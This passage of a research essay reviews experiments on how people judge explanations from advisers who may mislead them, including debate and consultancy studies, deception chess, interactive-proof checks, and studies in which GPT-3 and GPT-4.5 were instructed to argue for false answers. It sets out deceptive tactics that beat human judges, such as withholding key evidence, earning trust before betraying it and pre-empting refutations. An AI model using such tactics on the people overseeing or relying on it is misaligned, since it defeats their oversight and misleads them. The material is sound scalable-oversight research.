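The judge then has to notice that something was left out, and experiments suggest that people often underestimate what an omission implies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders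 who expected withholding to work did it more.

Those receivers at least knew they were playing a game about disclosure. Gehlbach and colleagues gave 1,261 people a hypothetical scenario about merging two schools, but only some of them received full information. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *The Illusion of Information Adequacy*, people rarely consider what they may be missing and so assume that what they have is enough. The Psychologist warns that the finding may not extend to subjects people know well or feel strongly about. That warning is less relevant to the saver, who knows little about private lending. If she has never heard of lock-ins, an explanation that omits them will look complete to her.

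Even a fully suspicious judge has limited time. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable. If the system has sixty relevant facts and the saver can take in five, she gets the five most favourable. She can infer that the other fifty-five are no more favourable than the least favourable one she read, but only if she knows that there were sixty and can rank them. Her problem is much like that of a judge who reads only the best of many drafts.

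Telling the saver how the system's developer makes money can backfire. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic, 2022) models a seller who discloses information about products partly to steer buyers towards the more profitable ones. When a rule reveals to buyers how profitable each product is, the seller loses this reason to disclose and may say less, which can leave buyers worse off.

### Rival interested parties

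A rival explainer could make up for some of what the judge doesn't know. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, provided the information is verifiable. They find that a judge who thinks strategically, and knows both which facts matter and what each party wants, may not need competition. For a naive or poorly informed judge, competition is generally not enough. But it can replace her knowledge and scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, she needs both competition and scepticism.

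The saver would benefit from a second adviser who earned money only if she kept her savings account. He would mention the lock-in without being asked, because any fact against the fund helps him. An adviser selling another five-year fund would have good reason not to mention it. Two AI systems trained for user approval become opponents only if a developer rewards one for defeating the other, as researchers do in AI debate experiments.

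Competition between advisers also doesn't make their claims verifiable. If one adviser calls the fund's loans safe and the other calls them risky, the saver learns that they disagree but still can't tell who is right.

### Checks with known error rates

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) try to make the judge's decision independent of how convincing the explanation sounds. They build on interactive proofs, a part of theoretical computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The judge asks the AI system for specific details, checks them, and decides whether to accept using only the results of those checks.

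Their main example is an organiser reviewing an AI-written conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. Before the dialogue begins, she lists every requirement, for example that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. In each round she draws one requirement at random, asks the system for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If a check fails, she rejects the schedule.

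The guarantee against accepting a bad schedule rests on two rates. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and let c be the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, where a botched check always passes, a false claim gets through one round with probability

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q).$$

The organiser keeps a running score that starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. She accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the false acceptance rate she will tolerate. Zhang and colleagues prove that she then accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the system writes and however it adapts to her questions, so this half of the guarantee doesn't require the system to be honest.

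A true claim has to survive every round, and for that the system must also answer adequately. If it always does, the organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least c^n, where n is the number of checks she needs. For a false acceptance rate of at most 5%, the formulas give:

| Chance that a correct check exposes a false claim | Checks done correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed acceptance of a true claim |
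|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 5 | 90% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 332 | almost 0% |

The bottom row is a schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict. Checking every requirement twice would take only 200 checks and, with the same rate of slips, would miss the conflict about one time in a hundred. Random checks are more useful when each has a good chance of exposing a false claim. Freivalds' check, a quick random test of whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly, exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with redoing the whole multiplication by hand. Under their assumptions about how often people slip, a person using the five checks would accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, compared with up to 6.2% for a person redoing the multiplication.

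The saver has no comparable list, because nobody can write down a complete set of requirements that all good investment plans and no bad ones meet. She could reject the plan if the fund wouldn't return her money within three years, but passing that check would tell her little about the plan's other possible faults. The method therefore lets her reject a plan but not accept one with a known error rate. Zhang and colleagues also need c to hold against a system whose answers are accurate but arranged to make checking harder, and a good average in an ordinary experiment wouldn't show that it does.

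They have not tested whether people can do the checks reliably. In their simulations, a second language model played the judge and questioned the first freely instead of running prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged answers by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without changes. On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

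## Human experts standing in for AI advisers

Christiano proposes an experiment on Arbital in which a few human experts advise a user who knows almost nothing about their field. They might be finance professionals helping a consumer choose an investment, or physicists helping an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. The experts don't care about the user or about what is true. The user has little time, and the field demands background knowledge, unfamiliar abstractions and difficult reasoning. The aim is for the user to decide nearly as well as the experts would if they cared.

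The user controls only the experts' incentives, much as a developer controls what an AI system gets rewarded for in training. For example, the user could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive.

Christiano thought that two to eight hours per trial would be enough to learn something. The experimenter could compare the user's answer with the ground truth, or with what the experts would have said themselves. Play money would be enough of a reward if the experts tried in good faith to win. He also wanted the same experts to face several users and work on their strategy together afterwards, so they could learn what persuades people.

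Christiano gave several reasons why humans might be too easy a test. Experts may follow the usual norms of civil discussion even when breaking them would help them win, and they may be bad at deception. An AI system could also have a larger lead over its user than a physicist has over an undergraduate, and its way of thinking would probably be stranger. The strangeness worried him more than the size of the lead. He expected that once AI systems were that far ahead, human contributions to controlling them would no longer matter.

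### Chess with dishonest advisers

In autumn 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety, tried a similar setup with chess. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and takes advice from three advisers who are stronger than both. One adviser wants the player to win, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. Chess suits Christiano's question because the player has to choose actions, and a chess engine can check afterwards how good each one was.

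*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) described the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers were rated about 1500 to 1600. They played against the computer program Komodo 12, which Zane put at 1200 to 1300. Under the standard rating formula, Alex playing alone would score about 9% against such an opponent, and one of the advisers would score about 85%. The game had a three-hour limit, and all four people discussed the moves in an online chat.

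Alex won in about two and a half hours, but he never worked out which adviser was honest. At the end he was 70% confident that it was Aphyer, one of the liars. He had focused on judging the moves rather than the advisers. He treated agreement among all three as a strong signal, and he avoided positions that looked risky even when the advisers strongly recommended them. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones himself.

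The liars had also given Alex a lot of good advice. Aphyer planned to win Alex's trust by being almost entirely honest and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. When Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move, Aphyer made up a worry that the queen could get trapped. Alex believed it and played something safer. The engine later showed that the danger was real, so Aphyer's lie had kept Alex from following Zane's mistaken advice.

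Later, Zane recommended a sacrifice that would have led to an easily won endgame, but everyone else found it too suspicious. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest adviser should hold back correct moves that look suspicious, but thought it very risky to help someone by being less than honest. Zane took the win as a hopeful sign, but had reservations because the gap in skill was small and the time was short. An AI system might also get many more chances to deceive, and one success could be enough.

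The second game had a wider skill gap between the player and his advisers. Max was new to chess and twice misunderstood the notation his advisers used. The advisers were rated roughly 1900 on Chess.com, and the opponent was a weaker version of Komodo. On move 22, one of the liars told Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook. He lost his queen on the next move and the game soon after.

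After the game, Max said he was sure that this adviser had been lying. He had identified the liar whose advice hurt him, at least by the end, but he still lost, while Alex won despite trusting the wrong person. The advisers could discuss very little with Max beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general strategic principles. That made it harder for the honest adviser to show why his advice was better, since a liar can appeal to general principles just as easily.

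Zane organised only two games, far too few to estimate how often players in this position choose well. Richard Willis posted a smaller variant that November, which LessWrong lists on its *Chess* page. Willis wrote the arguments of two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, and invited readers to choose between their moves. In one puzzle, readers could also question the advisers. One reader did so at length, then chose the deceptive adviser's move, which was a blunder, with 75% confidence. The reader had prepared several trick questions, but none was about the reply that refuted the move, because the deceptive adviser had already explained that reply away.

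### Stories that the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment at New York University. They recruited 19 people to act as both explainers and judges, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debate team members had practice at arguing for positions they didn't hold, which partly addresses Christiano's worry that experts would be poor liars.

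Only the explainers could read the science fiction story, which was about 28,000 characters long. The judge had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. The researchers left out questions that readers could settle from a sentence or two, so that one well-chosen quotation would rarely reveal the answer.

The researchers compared debates, in which two explainers defended opposite answers, with consultancies, which had only one explainer. Explainers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Much like Milgrom's salesman, they could leave out whatever they wanted, and they could interpret the passages they quoted however they liked.

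After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer, and either asked for another round or stopped. The judge's score was

$$\log_2(p) - 0.05t$$

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% at the start and stops scores −1, and one who is 95% sure of the wrong answer scores −4.3 or worse. The researchers paid judges by the hour, whatever their score, but ranked them on a leaderboard.

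| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Correct judgments | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quotation per round | 362 characters | 402 characters |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Consultants who defended a wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultancies were honest, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that honest consultants convinced the judge about 88% of the time. That is a truth advantage of 48 points and a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4, so judges had considerable ability to tell right answers from wrong ones even when they heard from only one skilled persuader.

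The judges were usually right, but they didn't know how far to trust their own impressions. Their average score in consultancies was below the −1 they would have gotten by answering 50% before the consultant wrote anything. Confident mistakes lose many points under the scoring rule, and the extra rounds lowered their scores too.

Consultants also showed judges more of the story than debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone consultant has to rely on quotations because the judge has no reason to believe claims made without them. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible if an informed opponent fails to refute it, so the judge needs less evidence.

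The researchers also read every session in which the judge chose wrongly and labelled the causes, often more than one per session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 24%, the consultant played to the judge's false intuition. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. There were about 25 failed consultancies, so these percentages represent roughly thirteen, six and two sessions, but they suggest that the dishonest consultants won mainly by leaving out evidence. Some judges did extract the evidence by careful questioning.

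In 46% of the wrong judgments, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. Better debaters and more patient judges could avoid many of these mistakes. But the researchers caution that better debaters would also defend wrong answers better, and that there may be dishonest strategies their participants never discovered.

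The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers developed the consultancy arrangement only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. The difference in accuracy was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The judges were also unusually well prepared, because they played the explainers' part in other sessions and learned the correct answer after each one.

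Debates about a hidden story are also easier for the honest side, because it can often quote a passage that exposes the lie. In 2020, Christiano had helped run debates on counterintuitive physics questions, where there was no such passage. According to Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters in those experiments could make long arguments that both sides knew were wrong, though neither could confidently identify the faulty step. This was not a significant problem in the New York debates. The saver's case seems to fall between the two, since she can check the lock-in but not the loans.

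### Explanations from people who mean well

*Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024), a discussion paper from the universities of Bonn and Cologne, studied how people respond to explainers who want them to be right. This provides a baseline for judging what changes when explainers want to win. The study used 15 financial questions with textbook answers, on topics such as compound interest and the returns of investment funds. Participants answered each question and recorded a spoken explanation for a stranger. They were more likely to get a bonus if the stranger then answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. They recorded over 6,900 explanations, many of them for wrong answers that they believed.

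A second group answered the same questions, then learned one speaker's answer, and could change their own. On some questions, chosen at random, they also heard the speaker's explanation. Seeing only the answer raised the share of correct responses from 55.4% to 59.5%. With the explanation, it rose from 55.2% to 62.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from listeners who were wrong and heard from a speaker who was right:

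| Listener and speaker disagree | Listener switches after seeing the answer | Listener switches after also hearing the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Listener wrong, speaker right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Listener right, speaker wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |

So explanations helped correct answers spread and had no measurable effect on the spread of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates grew from about 20 points to 33, and d′ from 0.55 to 0.89. The explanations in the second-hand car experiment made people follow both good and bad advice more often, but these helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The same pattern appeared in 14 of the 15 tasks. Even with explanations, listeners gave up a correct answer more than a fifth of the time.

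One question was whether actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments, earn more on average after costs than funds that simply track the market. In 57% of explanations for the wrong answer, speakers argued that active funds can adapt quickly when the market changes. This was one of the most persuasive arguments in the study, and among listeners who started with the correct answer, it raised the share who switched to the wrong one by more than 20 percentage points. The usual argument for the correct answer, that active funds charge higher fees, came up in only 23% of explanations for that answer.

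Truth spread faster partly because it had better arguments behind it. When a wrong listener heard a correct speaker, 55.8% of the explanations contained a sound argument, compared with 4.7% when a correct listener heard a mistaken speaker. But Graeber and colleagues estimate that argument quality accounts for at most a quarter of the difference in how explanations affected the two groups.

A larger part, around 60%, was associated with the richness of the explanation. GPT-4, a language model, scored each transcript for richness, meaning how detailed, comprehensive, well structured and nuanced it was. Explanations for correct answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, and each standard deviation was associated with an 11.8-point increase in imitation. The speaker's voice also contributed, but most of the benefit remained when people read a transcript instead of listening. Telling people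 the speaker's confidence as a number made no significant difference.

In the 2026 version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues report that listeners imitate richer explanations more, whether or not the answer is correct. When they experimentally varied the richness of the language, richer wording increased imitation even among explanations that human annotators judged to contain the same arguments.

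These listeners were using a cue that is informative as long as speakers are sincere. Someone who understands compound interest can usually say more about it than someone who is guessing, so a detailed explanation is more likely to come with a correct answer. But a persuader can add detail on purpose. If an AI system writes two full, orderly pages for every plan it proposes, good or bad, the saver can't use the amount of detail to tell which plans are good. Graeber and colleagues warn in a footnote that the link between rich explanations and truth may weaken or even reverse when speakers have an incentive to persuade, noting that political conspiracy theories often come with very rich explanations.

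### What changes when the explainer wants to win

The false acceptance rates in the two larger studies can't be compared directly. Listeners in the financial study started with the correct answer and switched to a wrong one 22.9% of the time, while judges in the consultancies started with almost no opinion and chose the wrong answer 40% of the time. The subjects, the medium and the amount of conversation also differed. The sources of the wrong explanations can be compared.

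In the financial study, people defended wrong answers because they didn't know better, and their explanations tended to be thinner and seldom contained a sound argument. A dishonest consultant, by contrast, had read the whole story and knew the right answer, and so knew which passages to keep from the judge and which could pass for support. The lying chess advisers also knew enough to recommend strong moves while they built up trust. Knowledge helps an expert persuader argue for the bad action, whereas in the financial study it mostly helped people argue for the right answer.

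A good record is also weaker evidence when the adviser wants to win. Ten good suggestions from a sincere adviser are a reason to trust the eleventh. Aphyer made good suggestions to prepare for a bad one, and they led Alex to rate Aphyer above the adviser who was on his side. Alex's habit of judging each move separately protected him, but it worked only because he could see roughly what a move would do. Max was much less able to do this, and the saver can hardly do it at all.

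Honest explainers also come under pressure to mislead when they have to win. In 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the honest debater said something false and the opponent exposed it. Michael and colleagues describe at least one case in which an honest debater lied, believing that it would help the correct answer. Zane considered something milder in the chess game, which was to stop recommending good moves that looked bad. The speakers in the financial study also had an incentive to convince people, but only when they believed their answer was right, and nobody argued against them.

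## An experiment that varied how persuasive the explanation was

In the experiments with human explainers, those who were sincere and those who had to win also differed in what they knew and which answers they defended. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) changed only the style of the argument. It used different instructions for explaining the same AI predictions, so some people read a plain explanation and others read something close to propaganda for the same prediction.

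The researchers recruited 320 people online and showed them tables of facts about strangers. Half guessed whether a person in the US earned more than $108,000 a year, based on old census records with dollar amounts adjusted for inflation. The other half guessed whether a secondary school student would pass a course. Before deciding, everyone saw a prediction that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had made from the same facts.

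Each half had four groups of 40 people. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw an explanation from GPT-4o, which was written with no instruction about style for one group, in a "persuasive style" for another, and in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the third. GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three prompts in 111 of 116 cases, and the researchers used only cases where the predictions matched.

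One case was a 28-year-old married executive who worked 28 hours a week and had made about $32,000 in capital gains. GPT-4o predicted that she earned more than $108,000. In the neutral version, it listed six factors and conceded that her hours were below full time, but added that executives often get bonuses and stock options. In the extreme version, it wrote that she was "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and called her short week "a strategic choice". For one student, GPT-4o dismissed any doubt as "a baseless attack on this student's evident potential and determination".

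The text appeared word by word, and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete, to discourage people from skipping it. After six practice cases, each person made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each one, and then learned the correct answer.

### The planned tests

Marusich and colleagues registered three predictions in advance, which stops researchers from presenting chance patterns as what they were looking for. They expected more persuasive text to lower people's accuracy, raise their agreement with the AI, and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy. The results did not support any of these predictions as stated.

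The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.44). The researchers also found no evidence that it changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

Agreement differed between the groups, but not in the expected order. People followed the AI more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction (p = 0.03). The persuasive style seemed to have a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant (p just under 0.09). With the extreme style, agreement appeared to drop back. There is no sign that either style was more persuasive than the neutral explanation.

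The result for accuracy does not rule out modest effects in either direction. Mishra and colleagues calculated that their second-hand car experiment, with 60 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of at least about six percentage points between two groups. By the same calculation, Marusich and colleagues, with 80 people per kind of explanation, would often have missed differences of less than about five percentage points.

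A rise in agreement could easily stay below that threshold. If the AI is right in a share A of cases, then

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = A \cdot \Delta_{\text{right}} - (1-A) \cdot \Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where Δ_right and Δ_wrong are the increases in how often people follow right and wrong predictions. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases. If an explanation made people follow right and wrong predictions five points more often, accuracy would rise by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points. Mishra and colleagues measured something similar. Written explanations raised agreement from 69.9% to 74.6% when the advice was right and from 60.0% to 62.3% when it was wrong, and accuracy rose by about three points. The two experiments may therefore have found much the same thing, although only Mishra and colleagues reported a significant gain in accuracy.

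### Patterns the researchers found afterwards

Marusich and colleagues then tried to explain why agreement had risen without a change in accuracy. They hadn't planned these analyses, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings.

The researchers first separated the cases where GPT-4o was right from those where it was wrong. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, and in some groups more. If that pattern is real, the explanations made people worse at this. But the researchers plotted these rates without reporting a test of the difference, and each person saw only about six wrong predictions.

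People also took much longer to answer after reading the extreme version, even though the clock started only once the text was complete and they had already had time to study the table. They may have been thinking harder about the case or puzzled by the writing. Times varied so much within the persuasive groups that it is hard to say more.

The last comparison was how many people scored higher than the AI on the cases they saw:

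| What people saw | Beat the AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 | 23.8% |

The two persuasive groups did worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the top two rows are combined and the bottom two rows are combined, a gap this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

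The share of people who beat the AI also depends heavily on the set-up. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar, earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. Only 2 of the 150 people who saw only a prediction beat the AI. The AI was more accurate in that experiment, and people made 40 decisions instead of 20, so a few lucky guesses counted for less.

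Unlike the newer experiment, the earlier one also had a group that worked without AI. Seeing a prediction made people much more accurate than working alone, and seeing how uncertain the AI was about that prediction improved accuracy slightly more (p = 0.049). An uncertainty estimate can show people which predictions to doubt, whereas GPT-4o argued for every prediction, right or wrong. However, the researchers checked the quality of their uncertainty estimates against the true answers, which aren't available for a new case.

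### How strong was the persuasion?

Marusich and colleagues checked their texts with software that recognises persuasive language, and the three styles scored differently, as intended. The scores show how persuasive the texts sounded, which is different from how well they persuade people. The researchers acknowledge that the extreme version was also exaggerated and manipulative, so the styles differed in more than persuasiveness. A reader who finds a "sword of triumph" in a salary estimate may well become suspicious. A system trained to get agreement would learn to avoid such phrases if they put people off, but nobody selected these texts by their effect on readers.

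The neutral explanations were also one-sided in the examples that the researchers published, even though GPT-4o had not been told to persuade. It had to state its prediction first and then explain it. It mentioned the executive's short hours only to explain them away. No group read a serious case for the opposite answer, which is one of the things Christiano thought a good explanation had to include.

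Telling a model to be persuasive also seems less effective than training it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Both worked by exploiting the models' ability to find and use information quickly, and where they increased persuasiveness, they also made the models' claims less accurate. GPT-4o had little opportunity to persuade people this way about a stranger's income, because participants could see every fact about the person that it could.

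Information that doesn't look like rhetoric can be more persuasive than colourful language. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, when the separate verdicts on a car's photographs and specifications agreed, displaying them raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement between the verdicts was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they were hardly independent.

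GPT-4o argued only for its own predictions, most of which were right. Readers would be worse off if a system could choose whichever answer was easiest to make convincing, or were instructed to defend a false one.

The task also gave readers few chances to catch a bad argument. A student with no failed classes, few absences and plans for university will usually pass. If such a student failed, a sensible explanation would still have supported the wrong prediction, and a careful reader would have found no mistake in it. The saver's plan is different because she could recognise the five-year lock-in as a fault if somebody pointed it out. The participants also got feedback after each decision, which she wouldn't get.

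Marusich and colleagues generated their explanations in March 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. They gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly similar differences between the styles, so they don't expect newer models to change the results much. But they made this comparison with the same kind of language-scoring software, and no participants read the newer texts.

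### Well-rated explanations of an energy forecast

Explanations can also persuade readers by being clear and well organised, and developers often grade them on such qualities. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, had language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's electricity use. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 then graded the explanations from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and helpfulness. DeepSeek-R1 had also written some of the explanations, and these got the highest average grade, about 4.7. GPT-4o's came second with about 4.3.

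In a follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations of this quality lead to better decisions. This time the judges were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, told to act like readers who knew little about statistics, so the results are only suggestive about people.

The judges saw a forecast for one week, the data behind it, how much each input had raised or lowered it, and the forecasting program's typical error. In some cases they also saw an explanation of up to 200 words. They then estimated how far off the forecast was. In one sample explanation, GPT-4o wrote that readers could reasonably trust the forecast to within about 25 kWh, but the forecast was 33 kWh too low.

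Explanations didn't make the judges significantly more accurate. In the first experiment they were right 41.7% of the time without an explanation and 39.2% with one. The second experiment repeated this comparison and added a placebo, an explanation that GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 had written for a different week:

| | No explanation | Real explanation | Explanation of another week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
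| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever it contained. The evidence for this is fairly thin. Compared with no explanation, real explanations raised confidence significantly, but the increase from mismatched ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, even real explanations did not raise confidence significantly compared with none (p = 0.62).

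A later experiment gave clearer evidence of harm. The researchers corrupted the forecasting program's inputs, for example by making a household's recent winter consumption implausibly low, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. Without an explanation, the judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts, and with one they caught only 15%. GPT-4o caught almost none in either case, so most of the change came from DeepSeek-R1:

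| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecasts accepted | 90% | 97% |
| Unreliable forecasts accepted | 45% | 71% |
| Discernment | 45 points | 26 points |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.41 | 1.29 |

DeepSeek-R1's sensitivity fell only a little. The explanations mostly made it more willing to accept any forecast. Acceptance rose far more for unreliable forecasts because it already accepted nearly all the reliable ones.

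These model-written explanations accurately described what had driven each forecast, but they presented the corrupted inputs as plausible and included no warning that the numbers looked wrong for the time of year. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, but they haven't tested whether it would help.

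## Explainers assigned to defend false answers

In the experiments on incomes, exam results and electricity use, the models sometimes explained wrong predictions, but nobody had asked them to mislead. In other experiments, as in the New York consultancies, researchers chose the answer the model had to defend, and it was sometimes false.

### Honest and deceptive verdicts on headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), for a total of 11,780 observations. After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict on the headline, and people could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, calling a true headline false or a false one true.

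One group of 289 people saw only the label "true" or "false", and another 300 people also saw an explanation. These group sizes come from *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues. The earlier version's larger sample of 1,192 includes people who judged trivia instead of headlines.

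GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". One false headline reported that Planned Parenthood, an American health care provider, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had not mentioned any such event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour for a campaign and named a city on the route. The deceptive explanation was more specific, although detail had been a sign of a correct answer in Graeber and colleagues' financial study, where the speakers were sincere.

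The published regression implies these average ratings after people had seen the AI's verdict:

| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

A deceptive label did most of the damage on its own. Compared with an honest label, it raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding an explanation moved ratings another quarter of a point in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline, so that people ended up believing the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. (For true headlines, the paper reports the larger figures of −1.72 and −0.72. These are interaction terms, which measure how much an effect differs between true and false headlines.)

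Honest explanations widened the gap by 0.22 points, and deceptive ones narrowed it by 0.50. If those effects stayed the same regardless of the share of deceptive verdicts, explanations would help people on average as long as that share was below about 31%.

On trivia, by contrast, a deceptive label alone led people to rate false statements about one point higher than true ones, and explanations made no significant difference. People may have had so little information to judge by that they simply believed the AI.

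### Did deception itself persuade people more?

Danry and colleagues also compared how far people revised their ratings in either direction. Deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.29 points more than honest ones did on false headlines, and 0.40 points more on true headlines. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotion, as fake news does.

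A simpler possibility is that someone who already doubts a false headline can't move much further when an honest explanation supports their view, whereas a deceptive explanation can move them across most of the scale. The published averages allow a rough test. If people moved only towards the AI's verdict, their first ratings would have averaged about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. The honest and deceptive cases give nearly the same starting points, so the assumption seems reasonable.

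| Explanation | Room to move | Average revision | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, calls a false headline false | 1.0 | 0.39 | 40% |
| Deceptive, calls a false headline true | 3.0 | 0.68 | 23% |
| Honest, calls a true headline true | 1.7 | 0.54 | 31% |
| Deceptive, calls a true headline false | 2.3 | 0.94 | 41% |

Deceptive explanations had more room to shift people's beliefs in both cases. Explanations that called a headline false moved people about 40% of the available distance, whether the explanations were honest or deceptive, and those that called it true moved them less. So people seem to have moved more easily towards disbelief, and there is little sign that deception in itself made an explanation more persuasive. But the judge needs honest explanations to be clearly more persuasive than deceptive ones, and these figures don't show that.

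Readers noticed some bad reasoning. An explanation is logically valid if its verdict must be true whenever its reasons are true. One invalid explanation supported a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand. Its reason was that the channel backed Donald Trump, which would not show that it had such plans. People's belief in false headlines was about 0.23 points lower when a deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Validity made almost no difference for true headlines.

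A valid argument for a false conclusion must contain at least one false premise. A reader who accepts only valid arguments therefore forces a deceptive explainer to state something untrue, but this only helps if the reader can check the facts.

### Conversations with an adviser that may lie

Danry and colleagues' participants couldn't reply to the AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which most participants could question their adviser.

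In the first, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. The correct answer is forwards. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and the students averaged 49%, about the same as guessing.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, in text conversations that lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The researchers assigned the model an answer to defend, told it that its only goal was to get the student to choose that answer, and allowed it to lie. They told the students only that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically.

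In the first four conversations, the model defended the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the model argued against the student's original answer. About half of the students had been right, so about half heard an argument for a false answer, regardless of group.

The researchers measured persuader success, the share of conversations after which the student chose the answer that the model had defended. Some people would switch answers even without a good argument, so the researchers compared this share with a chance baseline:

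$$\text{baseline} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

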